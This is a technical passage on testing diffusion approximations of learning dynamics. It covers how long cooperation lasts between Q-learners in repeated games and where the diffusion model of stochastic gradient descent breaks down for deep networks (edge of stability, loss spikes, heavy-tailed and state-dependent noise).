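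The diffusion approximation and large-deviation theory both predict a straight line, so only the slope can distinguish them. In this game, using the actual rewards instead of Gaussian noise raises the limiting slope by about 4%. The two predictions therefore nearly agree, and the diffusion approximation should pass this test. It should fail for learners leaving defection in the original game at ε = 0.4, where the Gaussian slope is 0.0123 but the actual rewards and varying sample numbers give about 0.0106.

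About 100 collapses per setting are enough to detect a difference of this size. Because the waiting times are roughly exponential, the mean of 100 of them has a standard error of about 10%. Fitting a line through the four settings then gives the slope to within about 6% with 95% confidence.

### Restarting from a saved state

Runs with different seeds usually differ in both their starting Q-values and their later random draws. If half of them end in cooperation, either difference could explain why the outcomes vary. An experimenter can separate the two by saving the complete state of a group partway through training, then continuing from it many times with new random draws. The saved state must include everything that affects the next update: all Q-values, the current game state, the contents of any replay buffer and the position in any exploration schedule.

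Suppose an experimenter saves several states and restarts each one many times. Let $p_s$ be the probability that a run restarted from state *s* ends in cooperation, and $\bar p$ the average over all saved states. The variance in outcomes then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\overline{p_s(1-p_s)}}_{\text{noise after the restart}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}_{\text{differences between saved states}}$$

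An average $\bar p$ of one half can arise because every $p_s$ is one half, in which case the saved states have no effect on the outcome, or because half the states always lead to cooperation and the other half never do, in which case noise after the restart has no effect. With *m* restarts per state, the observed shares of cooperative runs vary by chance even if all the $p_s$ are equal, so the experimenter has to subtract this sampling variance, about $p_s(1-p_s)/m$, before attributing the remaining variance to the states.

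The collapse test should start from a saved state close to the cooperative resting point, because the formula assumes that runs start there. Runs that start near a gap of zero may collapse early for a different reason.

### Timing collapses, including those that have not happened yet

The experimenter has to define collapse before looking at the runs. In self-play, collapse is the first update at which the gap falls to zero or below, which matches the quantity in the formula. With two separate agents, one may briefly prefer defection and then return to cooperating, so collapse is better defined as both preferring defection for several multiples of 1/α updates, an event that needs a separate prediction.

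Some runs will still be cooperating when training stops. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that their collapse time exceeds the length of the run. If we leave them out, we underestimate how long cooperation lasts. Suppose 12 of 30 runs collapse within 10,000 updates, after 4,500 updates on average. If the collapse rate is constant, the correct estimate of the mean collapse time is the total time all runs spent cooperating divided by the number of collapses, or (12 × 4,500 + 18 × 10,000)/12 = 19,500 updates.

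A survival curve shows whether the collapse rate is constant. The curve starts at 100%, and at each collapse we multiply its value by the fraction of runs still under observation that did not collapse at that moment. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant rate gives a straight falling line. A curve that stays near 100% and then drops steeply suggests slow drift, as in the deterministic model of Goll and colleagues. If the curve instead falls quickly and then flattens, this suggests that some runs are in a more durable state than others, or that a shrinking learning rate has frozen them.

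### What a small number of runs can prove

Suppose none of *n* independent runs collapses. If each had a collapse probability *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the result leaves open at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a collapse | Collapse probability per run that remains possible |
|---|---|
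| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten cooperative runs out of ten are compatible with a training method that loses cooperation in a quarter of all runs. This limit applies only to runs of the same length. If the collapse rate is constant, ten runs of 10,000 updates without a collapse show that the mean lifetime is at least about 33,000 updates. They provide no evidence for a predicted lifetime of 10¹³⁶ updates over one of 100,000.

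### Escape times from an unstable point

*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this kind for a simpler event. Two learners played a Hawk–Dove game, and the test measured how long it took for the difference between their probabilities of playing hawk to first exceed a set size. The learners chose actions by a logit rule and updated after every batch of B rounds, using the payoffs that both actions would have earned. Every run started with both learners playing hawk half the time. The mean time over 100 runs agreed well with a diffusion formula that has no fitted constants.

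However, this starting state is unstable. If one agent plays hawk slightly more often than the other, the drift enlarges the difference, so noise only has to provide the initial push. With *d* proportional to the difference and λ its growth rate, the equation is

$$\dot d = \lambda d + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2/B$$

The initial push is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda B}$, and the time it takes to grow to a fixed size increases as $\ln B/(2\lambda)$. With the study's values, doubling the batch size $B$ adds only about 140 updates. By contrast, the time to leave a stable outcome grows exponentially with $B$.

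Realpe-Gomez and colleagues also varied how quickly learners forget old payoffs, which can make a mixed resting point stable. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the escape time grew more slowly than the batch size when the point was unstable, in proportion to it at the threshold, and faster than it when the point was stable. This confirms the predicted change. But they compared the results quantitatively with a formula only in the unstable case, and none of the games has a cooperative outcome whose collapse the formula would predict.

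### Three equilibria with one round of memory

The main evidence that noise decides whether learners cooperate comes from Barfuss and Meylahn, who studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, with T > 1 and S < 0. Each agent remembers the previous round, and three pairs of strategies can be equilibria:

- Always defect, whatever happened before.
- Grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.
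- Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players chose the same action.

Under grim trigger, a single exploratory defection makes both agents defect from the next round on, and they return to cooperation only if both explore it in the same round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the same defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. Only win-stay, lose-shift supports cooperation robustly while agents keep exploring.

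The better-known tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is not an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues explain that in the donation game, this is because a learner facing tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating if it values the future enough, and by always defecting otherwise.

While permanent defection is an equilibrium at every setting, win-stay, lose-shift requires a discount factor of

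$$\gamma > \frac{2(T-1)+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

With T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, one of the two games in the study, the threshold is 0.5 when exploration is very rare, about 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 it exceeds 1, so no discount factor is high enough. Grim trigger has both a lower and an upper limit:

$$\frac{2(T-1)+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[2T-\varepsilon(S+T)]} < \gamma < \frac{2S+\varepsilon(1-S-T)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[(2-\varepsilon)S-\varepsilon T]}$$

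At ε = 0.1, these limits are about 0.38 and 0.90. A learner with γ = 0.99 therefore abandons grim trigger. After mutual defection, it gains more in the long run by trying to restart cooperation, because the other agent will occasionally cooperate in the same round while exploring.

### From half the starting points to most of the runs

The stability conditions do not determine which equilibrium the learners reach. To study this without noise, Barfuss and Meylahn replaced each update with its average and started from 250 random sets of Q-values, with γ = 0.99. The share of starting points that led to win-stay, lose-shift reached 40–50% at best, and only when α and ε were below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

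They then restored the noise by letting agents collect finite batches. With B = 2,048 or 4,096, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the share of 1,000 runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%. The shares in the other two equilibria rose and then fell, so noise must have carried many runs out of them. With 1,000 runs, an observed share of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 82%, compared with 49% to 94% for eight cooperative runs out of ten.

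The comparison uses different values of α with and without noise, but this probably makes the effect of noise look smaller, because 40–50% is the best noise-free result and α = 0.3 lies outside the range that produced it. The experiment also did not restart runs from saved states. It compared runs from random starting points with and without noise, so it does not show how much the outcome varies from any single starting point.

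Agents took on the order of 100,000 time steps to reach high cooperation when they learned in batches, and about a million when they updated after every step. The runs that updated every step also used a smaller α of 0.1, an ε of 0.01 and a γ of 0.98, so batch size was not the only difference. The batch learners, with α = 0.3, made only 24 to 49 updates in 100,000 steps. A diffusion approximation requires more updates than this, and each must be smaller.

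Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the experiment for batch sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 and five values each of α and ε up to 0.3. At a large share of the settings, nearly all runs had reached win-stay, lose-shift after two million steps. Few runs did so at ε = 0.3, and cooperation developed slowly at ε = 0.03. A larger α sped up learning but sometimes lowered the final proportion of runs that reached the strategy. Batch size had no consistent effect, although sizes of 3,000 to 5,000 worked well when α and ε were 0.1 or 0.2.

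The effect of batch size is hard to interpret because the experiment counted time in steps. A smaller batch makes each update noisier, but it also allows more updates in two million steps. Noise can push runs out of win-stay, lose-shift as well as into it.

Barfuss and Meylahn did not compute a diffusion prediction for the repeated game and left a formal treatment of the fluctuations to future work. Their results support the claim that noise matters but do not test any formula for the size of its effect.

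Their sweep could still provide a partial test, because only the ratio B/α matters in the diffusion approximation when time is counted in interactions. The settings α = 0.1 with B = 1,000, α = 0.2 with B = 2,000 and α = 0.3 with B = 3,000 all have B/α = 10,000. At the same ε, they should produce the same cooperative share after the same number of steps. Since the code is public, anyone could check this without solving the 16-dimensional diffusion. A disagreement could mean only that α = 0.3 is too large for the approximation to hold, so smaller values of α with the same ratio would make a stronger test.

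*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports similar cooperation in simulations of two Q-learners with one round of memory. The agents settle on policies like win-stay, lose-shift when α is low and γ is high. Otherwise, they become tolerant of each other's defections before cooperation breaks down. If this pattern is general, a drop in an agent's willingness to retaliate could be an early warning of collapse.

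### Predicting long-run shares

For the same game, Meylahn and Schäfer turned their comparison of value gaps into an explicit boundary. Cooperation should dominate if the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift exceeds the smallest under permanent defection, which requires

$$\gamma > \frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)]}$$

For T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold discount factor is about 0.54 when R = 0.8. When R = 0.6, the threshold is above 1, so defection should dominate at every discount factor.

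The boundary marks where defection stops dominating rather than where full cooperation begins, so its accuracy depends on how cooperation is defined. Across 13,680 settings, its macro F1 score was about 0.95 for predicting whether the agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether they would spend at least half their time in mutual cooperation. Near and beyond the boundary, agents often spend time in rounds where only one cooperates, and exploration makes even win-stay, lose-shift players pass through mutual defection.

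The long-run share is difficult to test at small α, where the diffusion approximation should be most accurate, because switching is much slower there. In these simulations, learners with a smaller α needed more exploration to forget their starting point within 200 million periods, so the main simulations used only α and ε of at least 0.1. Experimenters may still be able to time single escapes at settings where they cannot measure the long-run share.

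### Barrier heights from replicator dynamics

The closest attempt to predict cooperation in the repeated game from a Wiener-process model is by Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. It uses the stochastic replicator equation of Foster and Young for a population choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection. Let *p* be the share playing grim trigger and μ(*p*) the drift. The potential

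$$U(p) = -\int_0^p \mu(x)\,dx$$

is a landscape in which the drift runs downhill. It has one valley at full cooperation and another at full defection, with a hill between them. Schaefer measures the height of the hill above each valley and uses the ratio of the two heights, cooperation over defection, to predict where cooperation appears.

With constant noise, the exponent in a switching time is proportional to the height of the hill, so cooperation should last longer whenever the ratio is above 1. The Q-learners instead began to cooperate when the ratio reached about

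$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K(\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

Schaefer chose *K*(α) to fit the simulations, so the potential does not predict the location of the frontier on its own. Schaefer states that the relationship has no theoretical derivation. *K*(α) rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and α = ε = 0.05, cooperation requires a ratio of about 150.

Schaefer simulated 100 games at each of 150,000 parameter combinations and fitted only one constant for each of ten learning rates. The formula located the frontier across many payoffs and discount factors, though it was sharp only where grim trigger was well within its equilibrium range. Barrier heights thus seem to capture how payoffs affect cooperation. The fitted constants stand in for the effects of α and ε, which a diffusion approximation would have to derive.

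The simulations measure the share of games that ended in cooperation, based on the agents' strategies after one million periods. This share was lower when the initial Q-values were low than when they were high. At some settings, then, the starting point still affected the outcome after one million periods, so these shares are not long-run shares.

Schaefer also compared the Q-learners with people in 24 versions of the game from laboratory experiments. Once players had some experience, the correlation between the two cooperation rates was above 0.8. This suggests that people and algorithms respond to payoffs in similar ways, but it does not show that they cooperate equally often or by the same means.

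### Algorithms compared with human players

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learners in games with 12 combinations of discount factor (γ) and reward for mutual cooperation (1,000 runs for each). At the standard settings, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 games, and significantly more in eight. When the Q-learners explored much more during training, they cooperated more than people, by 2 to 4 percentage points, in the two games with γ = 0.95 and the higher rewards for cooperation.

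People mostly cooperated through tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms relied more on win-stay, lose-shift and on a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents using the latter strategy alternate between cooperation and defection. The difference between people and algorithms depends partly on the training partner, since grim trigger became the algorithms' main cooperative strategy when they trained with changing partners in larger groups.

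In these runs, exploration faded to almost nothing. Training stopped once neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. Kasberger and colleagues then froze the strategies and measured the share of cooperation over 1,000 further rounds. This measure doesn't show how long cooperation would last if learning continued.

A final share of this kind can also have more than one explanation. In the games most favourable to cooperation, about 70% of the algorithms always defected at α = 0.05, but only about 20% did at higher learning rates. Stronger noise may have helped the faster learners escape defection. Alternatively, the slower learners may have failed to learn cooperation before exploration faded. Saved states and recorded switching times could distinguish these explanations.

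### Lifetimes, shares and neither

The simulations measure different kinds of persistence, and only one compares a measured time with a diffusion formula that has no fitted constants.

| Study | What the runs measure | Type of evidence | Comparison with a diffusion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realpe-Gomez and colleagues | Mean time to leave an unstable point | Lifetime, but not of cooperation | Yes |
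| Geng and colleagues, Stag Hunt | How quickly runs leave defection at different batch sizes | Lifetime of defection, trend only | Direction only |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, without noise | Share of starting points that lead to each equilibrium | Neither | No |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, with noise | Share of runs in each equilibrium over time | Final share | No |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Share of time spent in each strategy pair | Long-run share | No, value gaps only |
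| Schaefer, Q-learners | Strategies after one million periods | Final share | Partly, with fitted constants |
| Schaefer, human players | Correlation between human and Q-learner cooperation | Neither | No |
| Kasberger and colleagues | Cooperation after learning has stopped | Final share | No |

None of these studies timed the collapse of cooperation between Q-learners and compared it with a computed switching time. The four-setting Stag Hunt test would do both with about 400 runs. Most of the computation would go to the smallest learning rate, where 100 runs would need about 20 million updates according to the formula, and perhaps twice that in practice.

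## Where the approximation breaks for deep networks

The learners discussed so far store only a few Q-values or probabilities. A deep network has thousands to billions of parameters, and changing one of them can change its response to every input. The diffusion approximation can fail even for a single network learning a fixed task, with no other agents changing the rewards.

### The diffusion approximation of stochastic gradient descent

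Training searches for parameters θ with a low loss *L*(θ), the average error over a data set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of B examples and takes a step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_j(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the *j*-th example in the batch. With time τ counted as α times the number of updates, the diffusion approximation is

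$$d\theta_\tau = -\nabla L(\theta_\tau)\,d\tau + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{B}}\;V(\theta_\tau)^{1/2}\,dW_\tau$$

where *V*(θ) is the covariance of the gradient across single examples. The noise variance is proportional to α/B, as for the table-based learners.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used this equation to turn SGD into a statistical tool. With a constant α, the parameters end up fluctuating around a minimum of the loss. By choosing α and B suitably, one can make these fluctuations resemble a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that expresses how uncertain the parameters remain given the data. The calculation makes four assumptions:

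- The batch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance is constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous equation to replace them.
- The loss is quadratic near the minimum and curves upwards in every direction.

The stationary distribution is then Gaussian, with the covariance of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Deep networks can violate all four assumptions.

Another use was the linear scaling rule, under which engineers multiply α by the same factor as the batch size B. This keeps α/B constant and therefore preserves the noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) justified the approximation rigorously by proving that averages of smooth functions of the parameters are close under SGD and the diffusion. But Li, Malladi and Arora pointed out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*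 (2021) that the proof requires α to be unrealistically small and doesn't specify how small. Simulating the diffusion directly also takes too much computation for a real network, because every tiny time step needs the full gradient and the noise covariance.

They therefore devised a test that needs less compute, called SVAG. It replaces each SGD step with *l* steps of size α/*l*. Each small step combines the gradients of two independent batches with the weights (1 + √(2*l* − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2*l* − 1))/2. The weights sum to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares sum to *l*, which makes the noise variance *l* times larger. With *l* = 1, SVAG is ordinary SGD, and as *l* grows it converges to the diffusion. In image classification, test accuracy stayed the same as *l* increased.

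*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) also reports that a simulated diffusion qualitatively matches SGD in training loss, test loss and two measures of how simple the learned features are. This evidence is weaker because the paper chose the noise constant separately for each setting to match the SGD run. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such equations can fail at large step sizes and treats them mainly as "simplification tools that enhance our intuition".

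### Finite steps on a quadratic loss

The finite-step error found earlier for a single Q-value also applies to one parameter with the loss λθ²/2, where the curvature λ acts as the restoring force. Each update multiplies θ by 1 − αλ before adding noise. If *v* is the variance of a single example's gradient, the stationary variances are

$$\text{SGD: } \frac{\alpha v}{B\,\lambda(2-\alpha\lambda)} \qquad\qquad \text{diffusion: } \frac{\alpha v}{2B\lambda}$$

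| αλ | Multiplier per update | True variance relative to the diffusion's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 20 |
| 1.99 | −0.99 | 200 |
| 2 | −1 | infinite |

When αλ is above 1, each step overshoots the minimum. At αλ = 2, each step moves the parameter to the same distance on the other side, so the noise accumulates without limit. Above 2, even a learner without noise moves away from the minimum. The diffusion never overshoots, because its drift −λθ weakens as θ approaches zero.

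The exponent in an escape time is inversely proportional to this variance. If the noise is Gaussian and the loss is quadratic up to the point of escape, the diffusion's exponent is 20 times too large at αλ = 1.9. Where the diffusion predicts an exponent of 20, which multiplies the waiting time by about 500 million, the correct exponent would be 1, and the outcome would not be metastable.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, ran 1,000 simulations around a quadratic minimum with learning rate α = 2.1. SGD escaped the minimum, but two standard diffusion approximations stayed near it. One of them includes a well-known correction that adds (α/4)|∇*L*|² to the loss. With one parameter, this correction strengthens the pull towards the minimum from λ to λ + αλ²/2, so it worsens the error above the threshold at which SGD escapes.

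The diffusion is accurate for small steps. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) finds that the diffusion, an exact calculation and simulated SGD give almost identical final losses in a quadratic model. By the formula above, αλ must have been small in the directions that contributed most to the loss.

A large product of α and the largest curvature suggests that the diffusion approximation is inaccurate. When the product is 0.2, the diffusion's variance is 10% too small. One can estimate the largest curvature by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix of second derivatives.

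### Why training moves towards the threshold

A network's sharpness, *S*, is the largest curvature of its loss in any direction. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that when every update uses the full data set, *S* tends to rise until it reaches about 2/α. It then stays near that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly, a regime they named the edge of stability.

Two opposing effects keep the network there. During most of training, steps that lower the loss also tend to raise the sharpness. Once *S* exceeds 2/α, the network starts to swing back and forth along its sharpest direction *u*, and the swings grow. If they have amplitude *x*, the average gradient at their two ends is

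$$\tfrac12\left[\nabla L(\theta+xu)+\nabla L(\theta-xu)\right] \approx \nabla L(\theta) + \frac{x^2}{2}\nabla S(\theta)$$

The extra term moves the network towards lower sharpness. Once *S* falls below 2/α, the swings shrink and sharpness starts rising again. Training can therefore bring a network to the point where the diffusion's variance is least accurate.

Not every network reaches the edge of stability, however. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using ten optimisers and learning rates α from 10⁻⁷ to 1. Each run had 200,000 updates and a batch size of 4,096. At low learning rates, sharpness fell below its starting value, and the runs closely followed the noise-free equation. At intermediate rates, sharpness rose. It settled in proportion to 1/α only at high rates.

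As runs approached the edge, the gradients of consecutive updates quickly stopped pointing in the same direction. Lee and Lee also measured a "first-order alias", which for plain SGD is half the relative change between consecutive gradients. They no longer consider the continuous equation accurate when the alias is above 1%. With small batches, sampling noise alone can push the alias past this limit, so both gradients should come from the same large batch.

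The threshold depends on the optimiser. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. Under Lee and Lee's stability equation, a network trained with momentum becomes unstable at a sharpness of 2(1 + β)/α, which is 3.8/α for β = 0.9.

### How batch noise lowers the sharpness

With small batches, sharpness settles below 2/α. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of this gap by adding batch noise to the mechanism above. Let *x* be the displacement along the sharpest direction and *y* the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/α. Approximately,

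$$x \leftarrow -(1+\alpha y)\,x - \alpha\zeta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{change in } y] = \alpha\left(p - \frac{r}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\right)$$

where ζ is batch noise with variance *s*², *p* is the rate at which training raises the sharpness, and *r* is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. For *y* to stop changing on average, the mean of *x*² must be 2*p*/*r*. Noise adds α²*s*² to this mean at every update, so the multiplier 1 + αy must be slightly below 1 to compensate. The resulting gap is

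$$\frac{2}{\alpha} - S \approx \frac{\alpha r s^2}{4p}$$

Since *s*² is proportional to 1/B, the gap should also be proportional to 1/B. Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.01, so that 2/α = 200, and three to five seeds per setting. Sharpness in a fully connected network settled at 207.8 with the full data set, 207.4 with B = 1,000 and 190.8 with B = 50. In a convolutional network it fell from 202 to 131 at B = 50. The gap shrank as B to the power −1.27 instead of the predicted −1.

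The experiments support the direction and approximate scaling of the effect but do not confirm the formula's absolute values, which are sensitive to how one measures *p*. The derivation also assumes that the landscape is constant and that *x* and *y* are nearly uncorrelated. It gives a stationary distribution for *x* and *y* but not for the whole network.

Smaller batches move the network away from the threshold, but not far enough to make the diffusion accurate. At B = 50, αλ is still about 1.9 in the fully connected network and 1.3 in the convolutional one. By the quadratic formula, the diffusion's variance along the sharpest direction would be about 22 times too small in the fully connected network and 3 times too small in the convolutional one.

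### Moment equations for finite steps

In November 2026, Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, replaced the diffusion with equations for the mean *m* and covariance *C* of the parameters across many runs. Leaving out two smaller corrections, they are

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = -\nabla\left[L(m)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(CH)\right], \qquad \frac{dC}{d\tau} = -(CH+HC) + \alpha\,\overline{H_b C H_b} + \frac{\alpha}{B}V$$

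*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. $H_b$ is the Hessian for a single batch, and a bar means an average over batches. In the first equation, a wide spread between runs pushes their mean towards flatter regions. In the second, the middle term includes α*HCH*, which the diffusion lacks. If there is only one parameter and every batch has the same curvature, setting the right side of the second equation to zero gives SGD's exact variance from the quadratic example, including its divergence.

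Curvature that varies between batches lowers the threshold. If its variance across single examples is κ times the squared mean, the variance of the parameters diverges at about

$$\alpha\lambda = \frac{2}{1+\kappa/B}$$

For κ = 4 and B = 16, this is 1.6. Most runs can remain bounded somewhat beyond this point because a few extreme runs dominate the variance.

Schmid and Murray first tested the equations on a linear network with eight parameters, training 800 copies from the same starting point. The equations predicted the average loss much better than the noise-free equation did when α was large or B was small. They also correctly predicted when the variance would peak but overestimated the height of the peaks, more so for smaller batches.

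The second test used a small nonlinear network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Schmid and Murray saved its state partway through training, then trained 256 copies from that point for 200 more updates. The predicted mean matched the runs to within sampling error. At low and moderate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value across a hundredfold range of variances. With stronger noise, the predictions failed as the distribution became less Gaussian.

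The networks had at most a few thousand parameters. A network with a million parameters has a covariance matrix with about 500 billion distinct entries, so the full equations are impractical to solve. A single mean and covariance also cannot represent runs that have split between two minima, just as an average value gap cannot represent a mixture of cooperating and defecting pairs.

### Loss spikes

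Varying curvature can also make the loss rise suddenly by orders of magnitude. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse these spikes in a network with one hidden layer of width *n*, trained with B = 1 on examples whose correct output is always zero. If the curvature for example *i* is $h_i$, choosing that example multiplies the network's error by approximately 1 − α$h_i$. The logarithm of the error therefore follows a random walk with average step

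$$G = \sum_i p_i \ln|1-\alpha h_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing example *i*. If G is positive, a spike is almost certain. If G is negative but α$h_i$ exceeds 2 for some examples, the error usually shrinks but can still spike. The probability that it ever grows by a factor *M* falls roughly as $M^{-\vartheta}$, where ϑ is the positive solution of

$$\sum_i p_i|1-\alpha h_i|^{\vartheta} = 1$$

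For example, suppose αh is 0.5 for 90% of the examples and 3 for the rest. The average is 0.75, so training on the full data set would be stable. But one example in ten doubles the error, while the others halve it. Then ϑ is about 3.17, and the probability that the error ever grows 16-fold, and the loss 256-fold, is 1 in 6,561.

A diffusion with the same mean and state-dependent variance gives a probability of 1 in 26,000. If 55% of the examples have αh = 3, the average is still below 2, but G becomes positive and a spike is almost certain. The diffusion never predicts this regime, because its typical error shrinks however strong the noise is.

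A large spike moves the network to a region of lower curvature. Gess and Heydecker prove that, in their model, the probability of the curvature falling substantially without a spike is exponentially small. One of their examples has a spike probability of about 0.25 even at a width of 10¹². The usual exponential formula for escape times does not apply to these spikes.

The model is very simple, and the proof covers only B = 1, but the criterion suggests calculating αh for individual batches as well as for the full data set. If αh exceeds 2 for some batches, spikes may occur even when it is below 2 for the full data set.

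### Heavy-tailed noise

If the gradient noise is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in a Gaussian, a single jump can carry the network out of a minimum. The escape time then depends on the distance to the edge of the basin rather than the height of the barrier, and a diffusion approximation can greatly overestimate that time.

*Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Battash and Lindenbaum, 2023) presents evidence for such noise. Battash and Lindenbaum sampled 150 parameters in each of three image classifiers, with a batch size of 400, and fitted both a Gaussian and a stable distribution to the noise in each parameter. The stable distribution has an extra number, the tail index, that describes how heavy its tails are.

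| Network | Error of Gaussian fit | Error with a separate tail index per parameter | Error with one shared tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| ResNet34 | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| ResNet50 | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.147 |

The heavy-tailed model fits better than the Gaussian when each parameter has its own tail index, but part of the improvement may come from the extra adjustable number. With one tail index for all parameters, the heavy-tailed model fits worse.

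By contrast, *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* reports noise that has finite variance and is close to Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora replaced SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 89%. They also proved that the measurement behind an early claim that SGD's noise is heavy-tailed could classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

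A finite data set allows only finitely many batches, so the noise at fixed parameters cannot have infinite variance. A heavy-tailed model can describe this noise over a limited range at most. Final accuracy is also a poor test of rare events, because two kinds of noise can give the same accuracy but very different escape times.

Even noise with modest tails in each update can create heavy tails across runs, because repeated multiplication by random factors such as 1 − αh produces power laws. The Hill index estimates how quickly such a tail falls off, and below 2 the variance is infinite. Schmid and Murray calculated the index from the losses of their runs and found that their variance predictions got worse as it fell. Researchers can check for heavy tails by estimating the index separately for gradient noise across batches and for the loss across runs. A value near or below 2 in either is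 a reason to distrust any formula based on variances.

### Noise that depends on direction and state

Many formulas for long-run behavior assume that noise has the same constant strength in every direction. For a single-example variance *v*, the stationary distribution is then proportional to exp[−2B*L*(θ)/(α*v*)], so the probability density varies with θ only through the loss.

SGD noise is rarely uniform across directions. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) stresses that a realistic diffusion must reproduce the shape of this noise. In linear regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. With 100 examples and 1,000 parameters, at least 900 directions therefore have no noise, and the learner can never move along them.

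The noise can also be larger in directions of higher curvature. Schmid and Murray explain that, for losses based on probabilities, *V* is approximately equal to *H* once the model fits the data distribution. The diffusion's stationary variance is then α/(2B) in every direction, regardless of curvature. For a barrier of height Δ*L* in a quadratic basin with curvature λ, the escape exponent becomes 2BΔ*L*/(αλ), so a network leaves a sharp minimum sooner than a flat one of equal depth. *V* no longer approximates *H* if the network can fit every example exactly, because the noise then vanishes at the minimum.

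In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) calculate how the noise changes during training. Deep linear networks multiply several matrices and learn the components of a task one after another, starting with the largest. The noise along a component peaks just before the network has fully learned it and then falls to zero. The stationary distribution is a single point if the training labels contain no random errors, and approximately the exponential formula above if they do.

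The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the task, but the qualitative results also held in experiments without these conditions. In these experiments, a diffusion with state-dependent noise matched SGD better than one with constant, uniform noise. However, the noise mainly changed how long each component took to learn, without changing their order, so average learning curves may look right even under a poor noise model.

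Escape times are more sensitive to errors in the variance. With an exponent of 20, a 10% error in the variance along the escape route changes the predicted time by a factor of about seven. One can check for this problem by measuring the gradient variance along that route at several saved states. If it varies substantially, the diffusion needs *V*(θ) instead of a constant.

### Flat directions and missing equilibrium

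A stationary distribution requires a pull back toward the minimum in every direction. Large networks often have surfaces of equally good parameters, along which the curvature is zero and there is no such pull. Where the curvature is slight, the pull may be too weak to matter, because returning to the minimum takes about 1/(αλ) updates. With a learning rate α of 0.01 and a curvature λ of 10⁻⁶, that is 100 million updates.

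Motion along such a surface need not be a free random walk. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes a result in which SGD keeps moving towards the flattest part of the surface when the noise covariance is modelled on the Hessian. Corlouer and colleagues cite other studies in which networks got stuck in flat directions or spread more slowly than a Wiener process would. A plateau in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the parameters have reached equilibrium.

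Some quantities do settle when deep networks are trained. Li, Malladi and Arora describe earlier experiments on networks with normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall scale of the parameters. With a constant α and a small, regular shrinkage of all parameters, the size of the parameter vector converged and the training loss reached a plateau. The runs then appeared to stay in equilibrium until someone changed a setting.

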